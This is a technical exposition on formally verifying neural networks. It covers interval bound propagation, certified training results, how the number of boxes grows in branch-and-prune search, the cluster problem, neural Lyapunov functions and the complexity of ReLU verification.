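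The proof shows that something similar happens in every ReLU network. The output of a network that classifies all the boxes correctly must cross zero at −1 and at 1. By the general theorem, when a network has the same output at two points, the IBP interval for some box strictly between them contains that output. In the example, the two ReLUs have the values $(0, 1)$ at $x=-1$ and $(1, 0)$ at $x=1$. Both pairs add up to 1, and so does $(0.5, 0.5)$, which the network never produces but IBP includes as soon as the box reaches $[-0.5, 0.5]$. For a general network, the proof traces such pairs back through all the layers to a box of radius less than 1 around zero, where IBP cannot prove that the output is positive.

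A network can still come as close to radius 1 as we like. Consider

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x-r) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-r)}{1-r}$$

for some $r$ between 0 and 1. This also crosses zero at −1 and 1, but both ReLUs are exactly zero on $[-r,r]$. IBP proves the correct sign around the middle point for every radius below $(1+r)/2$, and around the outer points for every radius below 1. With $r = 0.9$ the proof works up to 0.95, and with $r = 0.99$ up to 0.995. The theorem therefore rules out only a single network that works for all radii below 1, and doesn't contradict the universal approximation result.

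### Alternating labels and one hidden layer

The second theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer and holds even when the radius is not close to its limit. The data, which Mirman and colleagues call "flips", are the points $2, 4, 6, \dots$ with labels $-1, 1, -1, \dots$. A network is provably $\alpha$-robust on them if it outputs exactly the label at each point and the IBP interval for the box of radius $\alpha$ around that point contains only values with the label's sign. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, no one-hidden-layer ReLU network achieves this for $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more flips, where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is 25 flips at $\alpha = 0.1$ and seven at $\alpha = 1$.

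This happens because imprecision accumulates towards the ends of the data. The output has to rise by 2 between one pair of neighbours and fall by 2 between the next, so its slope must keep changing sign. In a one-hidden-layer network, the slope changes only where a neuron switches on or off. A neuron with a positive input weight is on for all $x$ above its switching point, and one with a negative input weight is on for all $x$ below it. Each reversal therefore adds active neurons at one end of the data or the other. These neurons' contributions to the interval width add up, even though their contributions to the slope cancel.

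A zigzag through ten flips shows the effect:

$$-1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-6) - \dots + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-18)$$

At the tenth point, $x = 20$, the slope is only 1, but the absolute values of the nine neurons' contributions sum to 17. For $\alpha = 0.1$ the true range is $[0.9, 1.1]$, while IBP gives $[-0.7, 2.7]$. Using neurons that face both ways would split the accumulation between the two ends but not prevent it. With $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ flips, the sum at one end exceeds $2/\alpha$. Over a box of radius $\alpha$, the interval's radius is then roughly 2 or more, which is too wide to determine the sign of an output of 1 or −1.

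The theorem depends on the outputs being exactly 1 and −1, a condition that the paper's abstract omits. A classifier needs only the correct sign, and then one hidden layer can handle any number of flips at $\alpha = 0.5$:

$$-1 + 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2.5) - 36\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4.5) + 216\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-6.5) - \dots$$

Around the points 4, 6 and 8, the IBP intervals are $[5,11]$, $[-55,-13]$ and $[101,359]$, all with the correct sign. Each neuron has six times the weight of the previous one, enough to outweigh the imprecision from all earlier neurons. Such rapidly growing outputs would be impractical, but additional hidden layers avoid them. By the universal approximation result, a deeper network can handle any number of flips at any $\alpha$ below 1 with outputs close to 1 and −1.

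### What splitting changes

Mirman and colleagues suggest that their theorems explain the disappointing results of training networks for verification, and conclude that no choice of network can regain the lost precision. But both theorems concern a single IBP pass over an unsplit box, whereas branch-and-prune can bisect the box and bound each half separately.

In both examples, one bisection is enough to prove that the output is positive. For $1-|x|$ on $[-0.99, 0.99]$, IBP gives $[-0.98, 1]$. After bisection at zero, one of the two ReLUs is zero on each half, and IBP gives the exact interval $[0.01, 1]$ on both. For the tenth flip, IBP gives $[0.1, 1.8]$ on $[19.9, 20]$ and $[0.2, 1.9]$ on $[20, 20.1]$.

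More generally, bisection eventually succeeds whenever the margin is positive everywhere in the box, by the convergence argument for branch-and-prune. The theorems don't establish how many boxes this takes. The three-point theorem also has little bearing on ordinary robustness tests, which use one radius chosen in advance.

### Training with interval bounds

In practice, people get networks with tighter interval bounds by training for them, which is called certified training. For each training image, IBP computes a lower bound on the difference between the correct class's score and each other score over a box around the image. The training loss uses these lower bounds in place of the actual differences, so gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise them.

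The layer formula explains why this makes the bounds tighter. Paths whose contributions cancel widen the interval but do little for the output, so training should favor removing them. It should also favor keeping ReLUs inactive over the whole box. This fits Krukowski and colleagues' finding that IBP came closer to tighter methods on such networks. Training usually starts with boxes of width zero and widens them gradually, because starting with wide boxes makes it unstable.

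According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods of certified training build on IBP. Two of these, SABR and MTL-IBP, relax the interval requirement to preserve accuracy. SABR propagates only a smaller box around a misleading input found by an attack. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss on such an input. Neither method affects the soundness of later verification, which uses the full box.

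In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned these methods systematically and compared the resulting trade-offs. The table gives one setting for each method. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within the radius alters the class. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

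| Images and radius | Training | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 71.4% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 52.6% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.2% | 20.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 40.6% | 28.9% |
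| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% |

These figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is customary in the field. When they tuned on separate images for CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse.

Certified training greatly reduces accuracy. Ordinary training passed 95% on CIFAR-10 years ago. Certified training at the smaller radius raises the error rate from under 5% to about 20%, and at the larger radius the networks misclassify nearly half the images. Certified accuracy at the larger radius has improved slowly. In 2019, Baader and colleagues cited a best figure of 32.04%, about three points below the figures in the table. Mirman and colleagues cited 60.5% in 2021 without giving a radius, but it must have been a small one. The best comparable figure is now about four points higher.

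### Whether training reduces splitting

Certified training can greatly increase the share of robust images that need no splitting. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 and verified them without splitting, using CROWN, a version of linear bound propagation. They also attacked each network; the share of images that withstand the attack is an upper limit on the share that any verifier could prove robust.

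| Training | Accuracy | Proved without splitting | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.4% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| SABR | 79.7% | 46.3% | 64.1% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.0% | 50.1% | 68.8% |

For the network trained with IBP alone, CROWN proved at least 92% of the true cases. In ordinarily trained networks, according to Mirman and colleagues, such methods can verify only a small percentage of the images that withstand attack. SABR and MTL-IBP produce more accurate networks, but verifying them takes more search. The originally published results for MTL-IBP were 51.35% without splitting and 63.24% with a complete verifier.

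These results don't show whether training reduces the number of splits on images that still need them, but the convergence argument gives a reason to expect it. Boxes narrower than $m/C$ need no further splitting, so larger boxes suffice if training lowers the constant $C$ without lowering the margin $m$ by as large a factor.

But some images remain hard to verify. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and didn't change how the settings compared. So about 1,100 hours went to images that the verifier couldn't settle in the first 100 seconds. That verifier, αβ-CROWN, can split neurons instead of inputs, so its running times are weak evidence of how many input boxes are needed. A direct test would compare the number of boxes needed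 for two networks with the same architecture and similar margins, only one of which was trained with interval bounds.

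## Why the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs

Splitting the input region into smaller boxes tightens even loose interval bounds, but halving the width of the boxes in all $n$ input dimensions multiplies their number by $2^n$. The amount of computation a proof needs therefore depends on how narrow the boxes have to be, which depends on the bounding method and the margin.

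### Convergence order and the basic count

The error of a bound on a box is the amount by which the computed upper bound exceeds the true maximum. A bounding method has convergence order $\beta$ if there is a constant $K$ such that, on every box of width $w$ (the length of its longest side),

$$\text{error} \le K w^{\beta}$$

Natural intervals have order 1 and in general no better, with $K$ no larger than the constant $C$ from the convergence argument. For example, in the network of 20 rotating layers described above, a box of radius $r$ gets an output interval of radius $1024r$, while the true radius is $r$. The upper bound is too high by $1023r$, or about $512w$, however small the box.

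With a second-order method, halving the box's width divides the error limit by four. The mean value form, a classical example, evaluates the function at the centre of the box and adds an interval bound on the slope, multiplied by the distance from the centre. Linear bounds that keep track of the inputs can also reach second order.

Suppose the margin is at least $m$ everywhere in a cube whose sides have length 1. A solver can discard a box as soon as $Kw^\beta$ falls below $m$, so it needs boxes slightly narrower than $(m/K)^{1/\beta}$. The number of boxes that fill the cube is about

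$$N = \left(\frac{K}{m}\right)^{n/\beta}$$

For $K = 10$ and a margin of 0.1, this gives:

| Inputs | First-order bounds (width 0.01) | Second-order bounds (width 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^4$ | $10^2$ |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | $10^6$ |
| 12 | $10^{24}$ | $10^{12}$ |

At a million boxes per second, $10^{12}$ boxes take about 12 days and $10^{24}$ take about 32 billion years. Bisection needs even more boxes, because it produces only widths of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first width below 0.01 is 1/128, which requires about $2 \cdot 10^{25}$ boxes for 12 inputs.

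The base of this power depends on how loose the bounds are, and the exponent on the number of inputs. If a better method reduces $K$ from 10 to 1, the base for first-order bounds falls from 100 to 10. With 12 inputs, that cuts the number of boxes by a factor of a trillion, but each further input still multiplies it by 10. The table keeps $K$ fixed, so it understates the growth if every additional input has as much weight as the earlier ones. In that case, $K$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the number of boxes grows faster than exponentially.

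Splitting every input is infeasible for image classifiers. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so halving each pixel's range just once gives $2^{784}$ boxes, or about $10^{236}$.

### Adaptive search

The basic count uses the smallest margin for the whole cube. Branch-and-prune does better, because it keeps large boxes where the margin is large. Let $m(x)$ be the margin at the point $x$. With first-order bounds, a box around $x$ can be about $m(x)/K$ wide, so it has a volume of $(m(x)/K)^n$. Adding up the number of boxes per unit of volume gives a total of about

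$$N \approx \int \left(\frac{K}{m(x)}\right)^{n} dx$$

For the function $\tanh(2x) - \tanh(x)$ from the run worked by hand, with $K = 3$ and a threshold of 0.4, the integral gives about 20 boxes. The convergence argument for equal boxes gave 32. The actual run used eight, because $3w$ overstates the error on most boxes.

The network of 20 rotating layers shows a larger saving. Suppose both inputs range from 1.5 to 2.5, and the property to prove is that the first output stays below 2.6. The first output equals the first input, so the margin ranges from 0.1 to 1.1. It would take about 26 million equal boxes to make each one narrow enough for the smallest margin. The integral gives about 2.4 million, which is still a large number for such a simple property.

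Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, proved a closely related result. They study algorithms that look for the maximum of a function $f$ by evaluating it at chosen points. The algorithm knows a constant $L$ that limits how fast $f$ can change, and it must certify that its answer is within $\varepsilon$ of the true maximum. The number of evaluations needed is nearly proportional to

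$$\int \frac{dx}{(\max f - f(x) + \varepsilon)^n}$$

If the smallest margin in a verification problem is $\varepsilon$, the expression in brackets is exactly $m(x)$.

Their upper bound comes from an algorithm that works much like branch-and-prune. It divides the region into cells, evaluates $f$ at the centre of each cell, and adds $L$ times the cell's size to get a first-order upper bound. Then it splits the cell with the highest bound. They also proved a lower bound for every algorithm of this kind, which matches the integral up to a logarithmic factor as long as $L$ is not too close to the function's true maximum rate of change. The lower bound doesn't directly apply to interval solvers, because they can read the network's weights as well as its values.

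Flat functions are the hardest to certify. If $f$ is constant, a single evaluation finds the maximum, but certifying it takes about $(L/\varepsilon)^n$ evaluations because a small bump could lie between the points the algorithm has checked. Similarly, adaptive search doesn't help when a network's margin is 0.1 throughout the cube. With six inputs and $K = 10$, such a network needs $10^{12}$ boxes. If the margin is 0.1 on only a thousandth of the volume and rises steeply to 1 outside it, the total falls to about $10^9$.

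### When the count stays small

The number of boxes grows exponentially only once splitting is necessary. If the region has sides of length $s$ and $Ks$ is below the smallest margin, one box is enough regardless of the number of inputs. Interval bounds can therefore certify image classifiers with thousands of inputs if the radius is small and training has kept $K$ low.

The count can also stay small when only a few inputs have much influence on the bound. For natural intervals on a box with side lengths $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the error is at most

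$$C_1 w_1 + C_2 w_2 + \dots + C_n w_n$$

where $C_i$ is the sum of the absolute contributions of all paths from input $i$ to the output. Take 12 inputs and a margin of 0.1. Let $C_i$ be 4.975 for two of the inputs and 0.005 for the other ten, so that the total is 10 as before. The ten weak inputs together contribute an error of only 0.05 if the solver never splits them. The other two must then contribute less than 0.05, which requires about 200 pieces each, or about 40,000 boxes in total. With bisection the number is $256^2 = 65{,}536$.

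A solver achieves this only if it splits the right inputs. dReal's default rule, which bisects the widest interval, would split all 12 inputs equally and approach $10^{24}$ boxes unless contraction reduced the work. Choosing the input with the largest $C_i w_i$ would leave the weak inputs unsplit.

The dependency problem can make the interval bound depend on an input that doesn't affect the function. In the rotation network, the first output doesn't depend on the second input, but the absolute path weights are 512 for both inputs, so a solver using interval bounds has to split both equally finely. Tighter bounds can therefore reduce the number of inputs that need splitting, which lowers the exponent as well as the base.

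### The cluster problem

Most of the boxes in a search often lie around the point where the margin is smallest. The theory of this effect comes from global optimisation, where branch-and-bound algorithms look for the minimum of a function by discarding boxes whose lower bound exceeds the best value found so far. Near the minimum, the function is only slightly above that value, so the algorithm accumulates many small boxes that it can't discard. Du and Kearfott analysed this effect for interval bounds in *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*.

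In verification, the function to minimise is the margin. Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for its smallest value, which plays the part of the tolerance in optimisation. (If the smallest margin is zero, dReal's δ takes over this part.) If the margin is smooth and has its minimum inside the region, its slope is zero there. At distance $r$ from the minimum, it is at least about

$$\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda r^2$$

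where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), or in other words the curvature in the flattest direction. Suppose the curvature is the same in every direction. Then the margin is at most $2\varepsilon$ within a distance of $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda}$, and the solver needs very small boxes throughout this ball:

1. With first-order bounds, the boxes have to be about $\varepsilon/K$ wide. The ball is $2\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda}$ across, so there are about $2\sqrt{2}\,K/\sqrt{\lambda\varepsilon}$ boxes in each direction. With $n$ directions, the number grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^{n/2}$.
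2. With second-order bounds, the boxes can be $\sqrt{\varepsilon/K}$ wide. The number in each direction is about $2\sqrt{2K/\lambda}$, which doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$.

With first-order bounds, making the margin 100 times smaller multiplies the number of boxes near the minimum by $10^n$, or a million for six inputs. With second-order bounds, the ball and the boxes shrink at the same rate, so the number of boxes there stays roughly constant.

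Du and Kearfott tested the prediction on functions of two variables. One was $(x_1+1)^2 + (x_2-1)^2$. For the first-order bound, they multiplied out the squares so that each variable occurred twice. For the second-order bound, they used the mean value form. The other was the "six-hump camel" function, a standard test problem with two global minima. The table shows how many boxes were left when all boxes were narrower than the stated width:

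| Function and bound | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.00625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares, first order | 119 | 236 | 467 | 927 | 1,057 |
| Sum of squares, second order | 13 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Camel, first order | 105 | 149 | 291 | 571 | 1,140 |
| Camel, second order | 35 | 23 | 29 | 29 | 27 |

In two dimensions, the theory predicts that the first-order counts double each time the width halves, and most of them do. For the sum of squares, the calculated region that the interval bound fails to exclude would hold about 115, 231, 462 and 924 boxes at the first four widths, very close to the measured counts. At the fifth width it would hold about 1,850, so the figure of 1,057 is probably a misprint or comes from a run that ended early.

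### How many boxes second-order bounds leave

The number of boxes can be very large even when it doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. Neumaier estimated this number by dividing the volume of the region around the minimum by the volume of a box, and claimed that it grows exponentially with the number of inputs even for second-order bounds.

Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013) pointed out in *The cluster problem revisited* that the volume argument wrongly suggests the cluster disappears in high dimensions, because the volume of a ball with a fixed radius tends to zero as the number of dimensions grows. Nearly all of that volume lies close to the ball's surface, spread out in every direction, and a box that overlaps only a small part of the ball still counts as a whole box.

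They therefore counted directly how many boxes it takes to cover the ball, starting with one box at its centre and adding boxes next to its faces, edges and corners where the ball sticks out. The result depends on how $K$ compares with $\lambda$. The table gives their upper limits, worked out for six and 12 inputs:

| Size of $K$ | Growth with $n$ | 6 inputs | 12 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to $\lambda/8$ | one box | 1 | 1 |
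| $\lambda/8$ to $\lambda/4$ | linear | 13 | 25 |
| $\lambda/4$ to $3\lambda/8$ | quadratic | 73 | 289 |
| $3\lambda/8$ to $\lambda/2$ | cubic | 233 | 2,049 |
| $4\lambda$ | exponential | 16,384 | about 117 million |

The limit is a polynomial of increasing degree between $\lambda/2$ and $9\lambda/4$, and it is exponential above $9\lambda/4$. The first threshold follows from the rough calculation above. If $K = \lambda/8$, then $2\sqrt{2K/\lambda}$ equals 1, so a single box is as wide as the whole ball.

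Meeting these thresholds can become harder as the number of inputs grows. Wechsung and colleagues work this out for αBB relaxations, second-order bounds that add a parabola to the function to make it convex. They estimate $K$ as $\alpha n/4$, where $\alpha$ measures the steepness of the parabola. To keep $K$ within $9\lambda/4$, $\alpha$ must be at most $9\lambda/n$, which is not guaranteed. For deep networks, $K$ is probably often much larger than $\lambda$, because $K$ reflects sums of absolute weights over many paths, while $\lambda$ reflects what remains after positive and negative contributions cancel.

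The analysis assumes a single minimum inside the region, with positive curvature in every direction. If the function is flat in some direction, $\lambda$ is zero, and Du and Kearfott note that even second-order bounds may then leave a growing cluster. The count also assumes that the error is as large as the definition of convergence order allows. If the bounds are exact near the minimum, no cluster forms.

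The minimum must also lie at the centre of a box. If it lies at a corner, $2^n$ boxes touch it, and it may be hard to discard any of them. Bisection can easily cause this, because if the minimum is at the centre of the starting box, halving the box once along each input puts the minimum at the corner of $2^n$ boxes. Some solvers avoid this by placing a separate box around a suspected minimum before splitting further.

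Wechsung and colleagues count only the boxes close to the minimum, but an adaptive search also needs boxes in the surrounding region, where the margin is larger. With second-order bounds, the box width there is proportional to the distance from the minimum. If we divide the region into rings around the minimum, each twice as wide as the last, every ring therefore contains about the same number of boxes. The number of rings grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the total number of boxes does too.

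### Kinks and constraints

The cluster problem for first-order bounds arises because a smooth margin rises slowly near its minimum. ReLU networks have kinks, and if the minimum lies at a kink, the margin can rise linearly in every direction. If the margin is $\varepsilon + Lr$ at distance $r$ from the minimum, the difficult region has a radius of about $\varepsilon/L$, while first-order boxes are about $\varepsilon/K$ wide. Both shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so the number of boxes near the minimum is about $(2K/L)^n$ and doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. This number is still exponential in $n$, and the base is large if the dependency problem makes $K$ much larger than the true slope $L$.

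Constraints can have a similar effect. Many properties apply only to inputs that satisfy a further condition, and the smallest margin may lie on the edge of the permitted set, where the slope need not be zero. *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization* (Kannan and Barton, 2017) shows that first-order bounds can be enough if the function rises linearly from the minimum in every permitted direction, and that second-order bounds can be enough if it rises only quadratically. As in the unconstrained case, $K$ determines whether the number of remaining boxes is small or exponential.

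But constraints can also produce a second cluster outside the permitted set. Where a point violates a constraint only slightly, the solver may be unable to prove the violation. Kannan and Barton give the example of minimising $x$ subject to $x^2 \le 0$. Only $x = 0$ is permitted, but points slightly to its left have a lower objective value and nearly satisfy the constraint. With a first-order bound on $x^2$, the solver can discard a box at $x = -0.001$ only if the box is about $10^{-6}$ wide. Covering the interval from −0.001 to 0 at that width would take about a thousand boxes, and the boxes closer to zero must be narrower still.

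Equations reduce the effective number of dimensions. Kannan and Barton show that if $k$ equations determine $k$ of the variables as smooth functions of the others, the exponent falls from $n$ to $n - k$, though the number of boxes also gains a factor that depends on how steeply the determined variables change. If a solver gives every neuron its own variable, a network with six inputs and 300 neurons has 306 variables, but the 300 neuron equations leave only six free dimensions. Adding neuron variables therefore need not increase the exponent, as long as the solver doesn't split them needlessly.

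### Lyapunov functions and their vanishing margin

In some verification problems the margin has to reach zero. An important example comes from control theory. Consider a system that moves from the state $x$ to the state $g(x)$ at each time step, and that stays at $x = 0$ once it gets there. Engineers often want to prove that the system returns to this equilibrium after a disturbance. One way is to find a Lyapunov function, a continuous function $V$ that behaves like stored energy:

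$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(g(x)) - V(x) < 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne 0$$

If these conditions hold in a region around the equilibrium, the system converges to zero from every starting state in any level set $\{V \le c\}$ that is closed, bounded and contained in the region. A neural Lyapunov function is a neural network trained to meet these conditions. Training checks them at only finitely many points, so a solver has to verify them for the whole region.

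The margin of the last condition is $V(x) - V(g(x))$, which is zero at the equilibrium. If $V$ is smooth, the margin's slope is also zero there, and at distance $r$ the margin is typically about $\mu r^2$ for a constant $\mu$. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) gives a more general rule for continuous-time systems, where the condition is that $V$ decreases along every trajectory. If $V$ grows like $r^p$ and the system's speed grows like $r^d$, the margin shrinks like $r^{p+d-1}$ near the equilibrium. With $p = 2$, this is $r^2$ when $d = 1$ and $r^4$ when $d = 3$.

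No solver can discard a box containing the equilibrium by showing that the margin is positive throughout it. Nearby boxes are also difficult. According to *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026), constraint solvers and neural network verifiers can return apparent counterexamples arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) describes the same difficulty with dReal.

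A common remedy is to leave out a small ball of radius $r_0$ around the equilibrium. The integral for adaptive search gives an estimate of what this costs, though not a proved bound. Suppose the margin is $\mu r^2$ and the region is a ball of radius 1. A thin shell at distance $r$ has a volume proportional to $r^{n-1}\,dr$, so the number of boxes is roughly proportional to

$$\int_{r_0}^{1} \left(\frac{K}{\mu r^2}\right)^{n} r^{n-1}\, dr \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{K}{\mu}\right)^{n} r_0^{-n} \quad \text{(first order)}$$

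$$\int_{r_0}^{1} \left(\frac{K}{\mu r^2}\right)^{n/2} r^{n-1}\, dr = \left(\frac{K}{\mu}\right)^{n/2} \log\frac{1}{r_0} \quad \text{(second order)}$$

For $K/\mu = 10$, and with the surface area of the ball included, the estimates are:

| State variables | Excluded radius | First-order bounds | Second-order bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | $3 \cdot 10^4$ | 140 |
| 2 | 0.01 | $3 \cdot 10^6$ | 290 |
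| 6 | 0.1 | $5 \cdot 10^{12}$ | $7 \cdot 10^4$ |
| 6 | 0.01 | $5 \cdot 10^{18}$ | $1.4 \cdot 10^5$ |

With first-order bounds, making the excluded radius $r_0$ ten times smaller multiplies the number of boxes by $10^n$. With second-order bounds, going from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. If the margin shrinks like $r^4$, the same calculation shows that the number of boxes grows like $r_0^{-3n}$ with first-order bounds and $r_0^{-n}$ with second-order bounds, so even second-order bounds no longer avoid the factor of $10^n$.

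The estimate assumes that $K$ stays the same close to the equilibrium. This is reasonable for a tanh network. Its slope at the equilibrium is zero only because positive and negative path contributions cancel, and natural interval bounds do not account for this cancellation. The estimate would be too pessimistic for a function written directly as $V(x) = x^2$, because the interval error in $V(g(x)) - V(x)$ then shrinks as the box approaches zero. It would also be too pessimistic for a ReLU network in which $V$ rises linearly from the equilibrium, because the margin then shrinks only like $r$ and even first-order bounds lead to logarithmic growth.

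Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) note in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* that multiplying $V$ by a constant gives another Lyapunov function. But this scales the margin and the error of the bounds by the same factor, so the number of boxes stays the same.

Leaving out a ball also means the proof no longer shows that the system converges to the equilibrium, only that it ends up in some small neighbourhood and stays there. This matters little to Wei and colleagues, because they study systems with persistent disturbances that may prevent exact convergence anyway. Their verifier uses bounds on second and third derivatives to get tighter estimates than dReal's plain intervals. It also runs on graphics processors, unlike dReal, so any difference in running time comes from the hardware as well as the bounds.

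*Hyperlyve* (2026), which verifies ReLU Lyapunov functions in continuous time, also excludes a small box around the equilibrium, but it uses linear bounds and tries to tighten them before each bisection.

Other methods cover the excluded ball with a separate argument. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* uses the mean value theorem to bound the size of a function near zero by the size of its derivative. The solver can then check a condition on the derivative, and the method needs no excluded ball. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* similarly uses a bound on second derivatives to show that an error term grows no faster than a known multiple of $r^2$ if the term and its slope are both zero at the equilibrium.

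Liu builds the solution into the network by taking a simple function already known to be a Lyapunov function close to the equilibrium and multiplying it by $e^{G(x)}$, where $G$ is a tanh network shifted so that $G(0) = 0$. Near the equilibrium this factor is close to 1, so the product is also a Lyapunov function there, whatever the network's weights. Bounds on the slope of $G$ and on the system's nonlinear terms give a specific radius within which the Lyapunov condition holds. Outside that radius, dReal or a neural network verifier checks the decrease after dividing by $V$ and a suitable power of $r$, which removes the factors that vanish at the equilibrium. The analysis therefore determines the excluded radius, and the proof still establishes convergence to the equilibrium itself.

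## What is unavoidable in the worst case

Under a widely believed assumption in complexity theory, every method for verifying ReLU networks needs time exponential in the number of inputs on some networks, even if it is allowed small errors. Replacing boxes with a better way of dividing the input region would therefore not avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

### Networks that encode logic puzzles

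Exact ReLU verification is NP-hard. If an algorithm could solve it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the problem's description), then every problem whose solutions are easy to check could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think that is false.

The usual proof starts from 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. A simple version of the reduction gives each variable one input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The network then adds up two kinds of penalty:

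- For the clause "A or not B or C", the penalty is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - (1-b) - c)$. It is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
- For each variable, the penalty is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2a-1)$, the distance from $a$ to the nearer of 0 and 1.

The output reaches 0 if some assignment satisfies every clause, and is at least 1 everywhere if none does. In the second case, rounding all inputs to 0 or 1 leaves at least one clause false, with a penalty of 1. Moving that clause's three inputs back to their original values lowers the penalty by at most the total distance moved, but adds exactly this distance in variable penalties. Proving that the output stays above 0.5 therefore amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution.

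Katz and colleagues published the first hardness proof in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange later corrected flaws in it. Both proofs use a cube as the input region. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that verification with one hidden layer is hard for essentially every input region that contains a ball, not just cubes.

In the 3-SAT reduction, however, a puzzle with 300 variables becomes a network with 300 inputs. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) point out in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that this leaves open how hard verification is when the number of inputs is fixed and only the number of neurons grows. That case matters because many control problems have just a few inputs.

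### Searching linear regions instead of boxes

For a fixed number of inputs and layers, a polynomial-time method exists, and it uses no boxes. The complexity literature writes $d$ for the number of inputs, $n$ for the number of neurons per layer and $\ell$ for the number of layers including the output layer, so there are $\ell - 1$ hidden layers. The method works as follows:

1. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a hyperplane (a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three). Together, $n$ hyperplanes cut the input space into at most $\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n}{k}$ cells, a number that grows like $n^d$. For 50 neurons and two inputs, the limit is 1,276.
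2. Within one cell, the first layer is a linear function of the inputs. The neurons of the second layer therefore also switch along hyperplanes there, and cut the cell into smaller ones.
3. The same happens at every further hidden layer. In each of the final regions, the whole network is a single linear function.
4. A linear program finds the exact maximum of the output in each region.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this takes $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps, times a polynomial in the length $N$ of the problem's description.

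Region enumeration has no dependency problem, and its running time doesn't depend on the margin. For the network of 20 rotating layers, branch-and-prune needed an estimated 2.4 million boxes to prove that the first output stays below 2.6. All the network's ReLUs are active throughout that input region, so region enumeration finds a single cell and its final step is one linear program.

But polynomial time for fixed $d$ can still be impractically long. With five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the bound is $50^{30}$, or about $10^{51}$. The exact formula for the number of cells gives about 2.4 million per layer, which lowers the bound only to about $2 \cdot 10^{38}$. A particular network may have far fewer regions inside the input box, because neurons that are stable there don't divide it.

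### What a fast algorithm for few inputs would look like

The weakness of region enumeration is that $d$ appears in the exponent of the network's size. A much better running time would have the form

$$\rho(d) \cdot N^{c}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\rho$ can be any function, even an exponential one. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. For $N = 1000$ and $d = 10$, a running time of $2^d N^2$ is about a billion steps, while $N^d$ is $10^{30}$.

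There was some reason to hope for such an algorithm, because Froese, Grillo and Skutella had found one for the related problem of deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. Its running time is $(d+1)^d$ times a polynomial. Whether one exists for verification was still unsettled when Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) posed the question in *Open Problem*.

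The 2026 paper shows that, even with one hidden layer, deciding whether a ReLU network ever has a positive output is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs $d$. This makes it at least as hard as finding a clique in a graph, a set of $k$ nodes that are all connected to each other, when $k$ is the parameter. If verification were fixed-parameter tractable in $d$, finding cliques would be fixed-parameter tractable in $k$, which researchers widely believe is false.

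A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, gives a more precise limit. It states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with $v$ variables in time $2^{o(v)}$, where $o(v)$ stands for anything that grows more slowly than $v$, such as $\sqrt{v}$. Nobody has proved the hypothesis, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

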